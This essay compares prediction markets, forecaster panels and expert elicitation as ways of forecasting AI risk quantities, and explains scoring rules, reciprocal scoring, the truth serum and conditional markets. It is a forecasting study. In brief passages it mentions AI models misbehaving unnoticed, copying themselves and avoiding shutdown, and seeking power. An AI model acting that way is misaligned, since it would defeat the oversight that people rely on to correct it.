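# Which AI risk quantities suit public prediction markets and which need private expert elicitation

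## What are the quantities, and what are the three ways of forecasting them?

AI risk forecasting means estimating the probability or timing of future events that bear on the harm advanced AI could do. Regulators have begun to ask for such estimates. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend that developers of the most capable models assess large-scale risks, and the code of practice under the EU Act calls for "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define the term and that specialists have not agreed on a meaning. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident into component failures and estimate the probability of each, but a general-purpose AI system has no comparable list of ways to fail, so much of the estimating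 relies on human judgement.

There are three main ways to collect that judgement. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A forecaster panel is a selected group whose members each give a probability, which an organiser then combines. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for drawing probabilities out of people who know the subject at first hand. How well each one works depends on the quantity, and the quantities vary a great deal. Roughly from easy to hard, they include:

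1. The best score on a named benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) at the end of the year.
2. The release date of a company's next model.
3. An AI company's revenue in a given year.
4. Whether a government will block or restrict the release of a model.
5. Whether a company will report that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own safety policy demands stronger precautions.
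6. Losses from cybercrime in a given year, and the part of them that AI caused.
7. Whether an accident involving an AI system will kill more than some number of people.
8. How much AI is speeding up research inside a company that builds it.
9. Uplift to bioweapon makers: how much a model's help adds to their ability to cause harm.
10. What a company's unreleased models can do.
11. How often a model that a company uses internally misbehaves without anyone noticing.
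12. The chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100.

Anyone can check the first few quantities on the list online. For those in the middle, someone has to compile an estimate or judge causes. For those near the end, only a company has the facts, or nobody does.

### How a market price becomes a probability

The basic instrument is the binary contract, which pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi, a US exchange, has a template called *MODELRELEASE* for contracts on new AI models. It is about a page long, with blanks for a company, a model and a date. The contract pays if the company releases the model to the public before the date. A closed beta does not count, but a release to only some paying customers does. Prices move in steps of one cent.

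The exchange pairs each buyer of "Yes" with a buyer of "No", and together they put up the dollar, as Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* explains. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents and No costs 40. One trader thinks the chance of release is 70% and buys 100 Yes contracts for $60. Another thinks it is 50% and buys the matching 100 No contracts for $40. If the model comes out in time, the Yes buyer collects $100 and makes $40. If not, the No buyer collects $100 and makes $60. Each expects a profit of $10, which is 0.7 × $100 − $60 for the Yes buyer and 0.5 × $100 − $40 for the No buyer. Leaving fees aside, Yes is worth buying if you think the probability is above the price, and No if you think it is below. Buying on either side moves the price until the two sides balance, which is the informal reason for reading 60 cents as 60%.

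The formal reason took longer to arrive. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, modelled traders with log utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters less to them the more they already have. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q, facing a price π, then buys

y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means buying No. At a price of 0.60, a trader with $1,000 and a belief of 0.70 wants about 417 Yes contracts, and one with $1,000 and a belief of 0.50 wants about 417 No contracts, so the market clears. In general it clears exactly when the price equals the traders' average belief. If wealth and belief go together, the price is an average that gives richer traders more weight.

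Their paper replied to Manski (2004), *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, which assumed that traders are indifferent to risk. Such a trader stakes the whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. The price π then equals the share of traders whose belief is above it, and the average belief can fall anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 60 cents, the average belief could be anywhere between 36% and 84%.

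Few people bet everything they have on one contract. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders are ordinarily cautious about money, the price is usually within a percentage point of their average belief, so long as beliefs are not too spread out. Their model is a better guide than Manski's for contracts trading in the middle of the range. But the gap between price and average belief tends to grow as the price nears 0 or $1, which matters for rare disasters. At 5 cents, Manski's bounds on the average belief run from 0.25% to 9.75%, a range of less than 10 percentage points but a nearly fortyfold difference in risk. Both models also concern only what traders believe on average, which can be wrong when traders know little.

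Three kinds of website publish such numbers, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets according to The Information, let people bet real money. Bets on a single OpenAI release had reached nearly $10 million by late 2025. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and must notify it of new contracts. For instance, its April *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) covers a contract on whether Congress will pass legislation limiting large language models.

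Manifold runs on play money, and users can set up markets on almost anything. In Manifold's *OpenAI (props)*, which includes a bet on the company's annualised revenue, an AI system adds the options and decides how they came out. Metaculus users enter probabilities or dates, which the site pools, and there is no trading. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), a question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, nine people's forecasts gave a pooled figure of 40%, with a range from 25% to 65%. A market price has no such range. In Manski's model, a price of 60 cents is consistent both with near-unanimity and with a crowd split between certainty and disbelief.

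### Scoring a forecast

Traders have a reason to be careful because they lose money when they are wrong. People who only state a probability need another reason, and their readers need a way to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to forty events and about 28 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if half the events in a class happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen.

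The Brier score is harder to satisfy with empty answers. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 0.7:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The person who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while someone who could tell the cases apart would get close to zero.

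The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The proof is short. Let p be the forecaster's true belief and r the number reported. The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when r = p. An honest report therefore gives the lowest expected score, and any other report raises the expected score by the square of its distance from p. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 for reporting it and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Not every plausible formula makes honesty the best strategy. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 1.

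A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known and recorded as 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. A promise to pay forecasters according to their scores is therefore only as credible as the prospect of eventually computing those scores.

### Asking people directly

The organiser of a forecaster panel chooses the members, asks them all the same question and collects their probabilities separately. The organiser then usually takes the median, so that one extreme answer has little effect. Members may be superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), subject specialists or a mixture, and many organisers let them read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts. Manski thought asking people directly might be better than inferring their beliefs from market prices. An organiser can decide whose beliefs to measure, whereas a market covers only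 the people who choose to trade, and the separate answers show how much people disagree. Markets have the advantage of rewarding accuracy with money, but Manski proposed that panels do the same by paying respondents under a proper scoring rule.

Structured expert elicitation relies on people's knowledge of the subject and doesn't require a forecasting record. The organiser defines the quantity exactly, often splits it into the steps of a causal chain, gives the experts a common body of evidence, collects each expert's estimates privately and combines them by a rule fixed beforehand. Internal elicitation is the same procedure among an AI company's staff, or among outsiders to whom the company has given access to its confidential information. Many of the estimates will never be checked against an outcome, so elicitation has to rely largely on careful procedure where other methods rely on scoring.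 That may not be enough, since Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from domain experts among the obstacles to quantitative risk models.

### Four properties that sort the quantities

*Resolvability* is whether someone can decide, under rules written in advance, how a question came out. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a contract on which model leads a public leaderboard at 10 a.m. on a set date, has three successive tie-breaks, the last of which favours the model with the earlier release. Nobody can write rules that precise for the danger AI poses to humanity, but exchanges can list related questions. For example, Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), from December of that year, covers a contract on whether anyone will mention existential AI risk at a White House briefing. That contract should be fairly easy to settle, but its price carries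 very little information about the risk. According to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026), the regulator's staff warned exchanges that broad template filings make it hard to tell whether anyone has evaluated the settlement terms properly.

*Horizon* is the time between a forecast and its resolution. It ranges from days for a leaderboard to more than seventy years for the last item on the list. A longer horizon ties up a trader's money for longer and makes a forecaster wait longer for a score.

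*Private information* means facts that only insiders hold, such as unreleased test results or launch plans. A clear example is how much AI is speeding up AI research. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that the leading AI companies are best placed to track this, and that outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They add that competition may make the companies reluctant to share what they find. Launch dates are also private at first, but some accounts that bet on them are suspected of belonging to insiders. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 on the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

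*Manipulation risk* covers both the price and the outcome. Someone may trade at a loss to move a price that others rely on, or may control the event itself. Under Kalshi's release template, the company that decides when to release a model is also the official source for whether it is out. Benchmarks raise a similar worry. In August 2026, Breen reported in *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards* that the CFTC had asked for public comment on benchmark reliability and manipulation in contracts on the price of AI computing power.

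### One question, three methods

A question from the middle of the list involves all four properties: will OpenAI report before the end of 2027 that one of its models has reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement?

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. For self-improvement, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, by 2024 standards. Critical means fully automated AI research. One test for Critical is achieving a full model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places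 GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the High rating on 18 November, so only the Critical level is left to forecast.

A market needs traders willing to take each side, and wording that strangers with money at stake will accept. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* offers a separate bet for each half-year and settles "as reported by OpenAI", but such reports can be ambiguous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity for an unreleased model, Astra. On 1 September, it stated in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The outcome of a contract expiring on 31 August would have depended on whether "cannot rule out" counted as meeting it. OpenAI can also change the definitions while a market is open. Its 2025 revision of the framework introduced the self-improvement category,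 where the earlier version had a somewhat similar one for model autonomy. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* avoids this problem by using the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023. However good the wording, the price is a probability that OpenAI will report a model reaching the level, and a model could reach it without OpenAI reporting it.

A panel can work from the same wording and does not need anyone to take the other side of a bet, but it does need forecasters. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025) drew 45 forecasters, whose pooled date for Critical was at one point September 2031. The companion question, Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), at one point had only one. An organiser who recruits and pays a panel avoids that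 problem but still has to brief it, and the public evidence is limited. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has a section on the evaluations behind the High rating for self-improvement but no section under that heading for evaluations of Critical. The panel would therefore be extrapolating from tests of a lower threshold, on a model that is already public.

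Internal elicitation can draw on better evidence than outsiders have. OpenAI based its August announcement on test results and expert assessments, and reached its conclusion only the night before, so no outside trader or panellist could have known it earlier. An organiser with access could separately ask each of the staff who run such tests how likely the model now in training is to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI already has part of the process in place. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and in an early version of the framework OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of forecasting risks for that committee. Elicitation would add a record of individual probabilities, including dissenting ones. The forecasters would need protection, because a Critical finding obliges their employer to put costly safeguards in place before continuing development.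 The company could ask about the capability itself, and would have an estimate even if it never made a public report.

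## Which AI risk questions can be settled, and what can be done about the rest?

A question about AI risk may be impossible to settle because its terms are vague, because the evidence is secret, because the AI company it concerns decides the answer, or because nobody could collect the winnings after the event, as with a bet on human extinction. Many questions have more than one of these problems. Better drafting can fix vague terms, but it can't solve the payment problem.

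### Vague terms and narrow ones

"Will AI cause a disaster?" is too vague to bet on, so question writers replace "disaster" with a measurable threshold. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. With a threshold, two people reading the same news reports are much more likely to agree on the answer, although someone still has to judge whether AI drove the event.

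Precise wording also has a drawback, because an event can fall just outside it. In the same survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both, so the directive did not count as restricting an initial release.

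Someone who expected a government to step in within weeks gets no credit, despite being right in the sense that most policymakers would care about. But the exclusion matters, because some forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a product rather than its release. The June directive fits that argument, so counting it as a Yes would have penalised them for a distinction they got right. A better remedy is to ask a second question in advance that covers restrictions of any kind, before or after release.

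### Secret evidence

Other questions are clear enough but depend on facts that outsiders cannot see. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra gave an unusually precise definition of nearly full automation of AI research. The milestone is reached if the company in the lead at the end of 2026 could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra put the chance at 10%. No company will run that experiment, and the records needed to estimate the result well are inside the company.

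A company could show those records to a few trusted judges and let them announce a verdict. A market could use that verdict to settle its question, but traders would be betting on what the judges will decide, so knowing the judges might help a trader more than knowing the facts. When a company refuses access, question writers usually rely on what it publishes.

### When the company decides the answer

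In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, opened a survey of forecasts about AI in 2025. Four of its questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The ratings used the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had four risk categories and four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Under the wording given in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), a question would resolve Yes if OpenAI reported a model at the higher level, before safeguards, by 31 December 2025. The survey drew 421 respondents, who could skip questions. Epoch AI, a research group, later published the median forecasts and the results.

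| Risk category | Rise asked about | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | None, as OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Two of the survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings settled early and without trouble. OpenAI rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium for autonomy. On the persuasion question, the survey's median was 40%, while a copy of the question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, stood at 15% at one point. There is no way to find out which forecast was better, because OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and the new version did not track persuasion.

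After the new framework changed the definition of biological and chemical risk, Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 to record the CBRN question as ambiguous. The final tally counts it as a Yes. Epoch AI's reading is that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which a model could meet by giving meaningfully better help to people with only basic training. That decision is reasonable, but the forecasters' record depends heavily on it. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 over the three settled questions, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.14 without the CBRN question.

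The forecasts also mixed beliefs about capability with beliefs about disclosure. A forecaster who thought the CBRN capability was 60% likely, and saw a 50% chance that OpenAI would disclose it, would have answered 30%, as would one who thought the capability was 30% likely and disclosure was certain. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents overestimated OpenAI's reasons to under-report, but thinks the forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help novices.

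One of the Manifold markets freezes its definitions so that later rewrites don't change the question. The question may still be impossible to settle if a company stops running or publishing the tests that the old definitions require.

### Bets on the end of the world

A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction is worthless to the buyer because it pays only when nobody is left to collect. Someone who puts the risk at 90% has no more reason to buy the contract at 5 cents than someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, and anyone can sell it without fear of having to pay. The price should therefore sit near zero whatever traders believe, so a low price is not evidence that the risk is low. Lesser catastrophes have a weaker form of the problem, since survivors may find that the exchange has failed or that dollars buy very little.

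In a prepaid bet, the person who doubts that a catastrophe will happen pays now, and the person who fears it pays back a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date. The best-known example is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and the economist Bryan Caplan. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 even if he is right, and Caplan is owed money only if the world survives and he can be paid.

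It is harder to get a probability out of the terms. Suppose that money earns a return of r a year above inflation. Over 13 years Caplan's $100 would have grown to 100(1 + r)¹³, so if p is the chance of doom, the bet is fair when

(1 − p) × 200 = 100(1 + r)¹³.

The break-even probability p is 50% with no interest, 35% at 2% a year, and 6% at 5%. It depends on the interest rate at least as much as on anything to do with AI.

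Doubling in 13 years also amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A worried person who can get a bank loan for less is better off taking the loan, since neither debt would be repaid if the world ended. A commenter on Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, and asked whether any bet could suit both sides when one could invest the money and the other could take out loans. The doubter must also trust the other party to be solvent years later, and a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment. Prepaid bets can show that both people are sincere, but they measure probabilities poorly.

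### Reciprocal scoring

If a question will never be resolved, an organiser can still pay forecasters based on other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records, splitting them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Each person's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their prediction and the actual median. If you expect the other group to work hard and report what they find, your best guess at their median is your own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can expect each other to choose without having arranged it.

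Unfortunately, forecasters can also match each other's answers without doing serious work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will arrive at the same number, they have to do it too to win the prize. The method therefore needs at least some forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake, and the others need to know that such forecasters are in the group.

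Private information causes more trouble, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with public facts that are hard to find, but outsiders have no chance of discovering an AI company's unreleased test results. An employee on a mixed panel would earn more by leaving out what only employees know. To use the method on such questions, the organiser would have to give both groups the same confidential files.

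In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a randomised test in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of the month. One third competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another third for $100 prizes for coming closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters. The remaining third knew that the organisers would draw the winners at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the random-draw group. On a second measure, which took in each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes, but still better than the random-draw group.

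The experiment shows that people will put real effort into predicting experts. It is weaker evidence about questions that can't be settled, such as the risk of extinction, because the superforecasters whom participants were predicting were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, and the true figures were due within weeks.

A second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 policies and combinations of policies would save from Covid. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecast of total deaths, which anyone could check, was far too low. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters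 who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average the difference was only about 15%.

Reciprocal scoring directly rewards agreement, and it rewards truth only to the extent that forecasters expect one another to aim for the truth and find it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for using it on long-range dangers because no other method can score those forecasts in time. But a superforecaster who came to believe that the risk from AI was 10%, and knew that the others' forecasts were near 0.1%, would score best by reporting 0.1%. The method would then suppress the dissent that an organiser most needs to hear.

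### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gives people in the minority a reason to say what they think. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of the group will pick each option. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, set it out, the score for an answer is

log(x / ȳ),

where x is the share of people who gave that answer and ȳ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. Answers that are more common than the group expected earn a positive score. A separate score rewards good predictions.

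Suppose an organiser asks 100 biosecurity experts whether a particular AI model would help a novice build a weapon. Forty say Yes and 60 say No. Each Yes expert predicted that 40% would say Yes, and each No expert predicted that 20% would.

- For Yes, the geometric mean of the predictions is 0.4^0.4 × 0.2^0.6 ≈ 0.264, and the score is ln(0.40 / 0.264) ≈ 0.42.
- For No, it is 0.6^0.4 × 0.8^0.6 ≈ 0.713, and the score is ln(0.60 / 0.713) ≈ −0.17.

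Yes wins although most of the experts said No.

Experts have a reason to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of how common it is. An expert who answers Yes expects 40% to say Yes and assumes that those who disagree predicted fewer. She therefore expects the group's average prediction to be below 40%, which would make Yes surprisingly common. An expert who answers No expects 80% to say No, assumes that the Yes camp predicted fewer, and concludes that No will be surprisingly common. One of them will be wrong, but each expects to do better by answering honestly.

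To test this, Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. Respondents who were paid according to their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes than a control group did, and about as many of the real items. This held even when the experimenters offered them ten cents for every item they claimed to know. In another experiment, the truth serum worked better than asking people to sign an oath. The proof behind the truth serum assumes that respondents start from a common prior (the same beliefs before they consult their own opinion) and then update by Bayes' rule. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents do either, and honesty is not the only equilibrium.

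The "truth" in the serum's name means sincerity. People know whether they recognise a name, but they can't tell by introspection whether AI will cause a catastrophe. On such questions the serum can at most produce an honest opinion, which would be useful where employees feel pressure to give their company's view.

One variant treats the surprisingly popular answer as the one more likely to be correct. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that this method has a big advantage over prediction markets, because the organisers never need to learn the truth and so can use it on almost any topic. In the example above it would pick Yes. It would also pick Yes if the organiser had invited more worried experts than the others realised, so the result can depend on who is invited.

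### Self-resolving markets

Both of those methods collect answers separately. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead have people forecast one after another, each seeing all the forecasts so far. After every forecast the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one. If q is your forecast, q′ is the one before it and r is the final one, the payment is

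r log(q / q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q′)).

Suppose you raise the forecast from 20% to 40%. You gain 0.20 if the final forecast is 50% and lose 0.19 if it is 10%. Repeating the previous forecast always pays nothing, so participants cannot earn money by all copying the same number.

The final forecast is used in place of the true answer because the final forecaster has seen all the other forecasts and so has the most information. An early forecaster might exaggerate to try to push the final forecast towards certainty, since two confident forecasts that agree pay more than two hesitant ones. The paper proves that this stops being worthwhile once enough people with independent information forecast in between, because their evidence outweighs the exaggeration. The proof requires all participants to be rational and risk-neutral, to share a common prior, and to each have some evidence of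 their own that is independent of the others' evidence given the true answer.

The paper contains proofs and no experiment, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe the test results for related methods as limited and mixed. They also warn that very small probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a critical survey of the field, discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled on its own final prices when the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders thought they were in an ordinary one. The survey argues that if traders know from the start that an ordinary market will settle on its last price, the result is a bubble with no fundamental value.

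The random ending and the flat fees are meant to improve on that. Even so, participants are paid for agreeing with the best-informed participant. This comes close to rewarding truth when their combined evidence is good, but if they all start from the same mistake, the payments won't correct it. The design also assumes that participants share a common prior, which is hard to believe for AI risk. It builds on a theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that rational people who share a prior and know each other's final probabilities cannot go on disagreeing, but well-informed people plainly do go on disagreeing about AI risk.

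### Near-term questions that would change long-run beliefs

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested the disagreement by bringing together 22 people with opposing views. The sceptical camp was nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned camp was 11 subject experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and over video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the concerned camp's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

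The participants' main job was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and could be expected to change beliefs about 2100 the most. A forecaster's beliefs about a crux have to fit with their long-run forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux).

In an invented example, a concerned forecaster gives a crux event a 50% chance, and would raise their estimate of AI risk from 20% to 30% if it happened or lower it to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, and would raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.75% or lower it to 0.05%. If the event does not happen, the gap between them halves, from about 20 percentage points to 10. If it does happen, the gap grows to 29 points, even though both are more worried. The same crux can therefore narrow a disagreement or widen it, and its value depends on how likely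 each answer is.

One of the strongest real cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But for the median pair of participants, one of the top cruxes could be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. The two camps also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned participants' best ones were about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, though they are among the easiest things to run a market on.

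Much of the disagreement concerns what happens after 2030. The concerned camp's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Results from this decade are unlikely to settle that difference. The two camps were not far apart on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which they put at 40% and 30% respectively.

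Unlike methods that score people against their peers, cruxes let an organiser reward accuracy, but only for the near-term part. Anyone can check in 2030 whether the event happened, but there is no way to check whether 30% was the right estimate of catastrophe after a Yes, or to force a forecaster to make the change they promised. Writing the promises down beforehand at least makes it obvious when someone breaks one. METR (2025) and the institute ran a similar pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, who forecast how AI progress would accelerate and affect society under several hypothetical test results.

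Cruxes can also depend on agreement. One of the most informative cruxes for both camps in the 2023 project was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Most of the project's questions resolve by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a camp about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

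## Who can estimate the effect of a capability or a safeguard?

The estimates inside a crux, such as the risk of catastrophe if some nearer event happens, are conditional forecasts. Policymakers also need them because many risk quantities are differences between two worlds. Uplift to bioweapon makers, for example, compares a world where AI models can coach novices through laboratory work with one where they can't. The value of a safeguard is the risk without it minus the risk with it. Only one of the two worlds will ever exist, so nobody can observe the difference directly.

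### Conditional markets

A conditional market tries to price a risk separately with and without a given action. Suppose a contract on a serious cyberattack costs 12 cents and applies only if a company publishes the weights of its next model, the files that let anyone run it. If the company publishes them, the trade stands and the contract pays out if there is an attack. If it doesn't, the exchange cancels the trade and refunds the 12 cents. A second market covers the case where the company doesn't publish, and the difference between the two prices looks like the effect of publishing.

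Because of the refund, traders only have to consider the case where the condition holds. Someone who thinks an attack would be 20% likely after publication expects to make 8 cents on the contract if the company publishes, and breaks even if it doesn't. The contract is worth buying at any price below 20 cents, however unlikely publication is. But if the chance of publication is only 10%, the expected profit falls to 0.8 cents, so people have little reason to trade in markets on unlikely conditions.

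*Conditional Markets*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gets the same kind of number from the prices of ordinary contracts. If a contract on a troop movement costs 20 cents, and a contract on a troop movement followed by war costs 3 cents, the implied probability of war if the troops move is 3/20, or 15%.

We can check a conditional market's price against events only if its condition comes true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a forecast can influence which condition comes true, as when a forecast of rising Covid cases leads governments to impose distancing.

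A bigger problem is that a hidden factor may affect both the condition and the outcome. In the invented example below, a company must decide whether to put a strict filter on a new model. Before deciding, it will see the results of its private safety tests, which traders can't see. The filter reduces the chance of serious misuse whatever the tests show.

| Private test results | Chance that the company adds the filter | Chance of misuse with the filter | Chance of misuse without it |
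|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming (50% likely) | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| Reassuring (50% likely) | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Conditional market price | | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Risk if a coin toss decided | | 3.5% | 6.0% |

If the company adds the filter, there is an 80% chance that the tests were alarming, so the fair price is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5.0%. If it doesn't, that chance is 20%, and the fair price is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The filter removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, but comparing the prices makes it seem to add 1.4. Both prices are correct, because adding a filter is evidence that the tests were alarming. A regulator who took the difference between them as the filter's effect would discourage companies from using a filter that works.

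### Dynomight's objection and Hanson's reply

Hanson has long argued that organisations should make decisions by comparing conditional prices, a system he calls futarchy. The main published criticism is *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, though *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the basic point in 2015. Dynomight imagines that the chair of Tesla's board uses markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would be slightly better but still expect a lower share price if the chair fires Musk, because the firing would suggest that the chair hates Musk enough to damage the company.

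Promising to follow the market's prices doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an organiser will flip whichever of two coins has the more expensive contract, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to discover the truth about B before the market closes should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If the discovery is certain, B is therefore worth buying at any price below $1.

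Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can fix this if the exchange cancels bets when the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about what will happen if the bet stands but disagree about what would happen if it didn't. They expect the same return, so they bid the same amount, even though they disagree about how good the option is.

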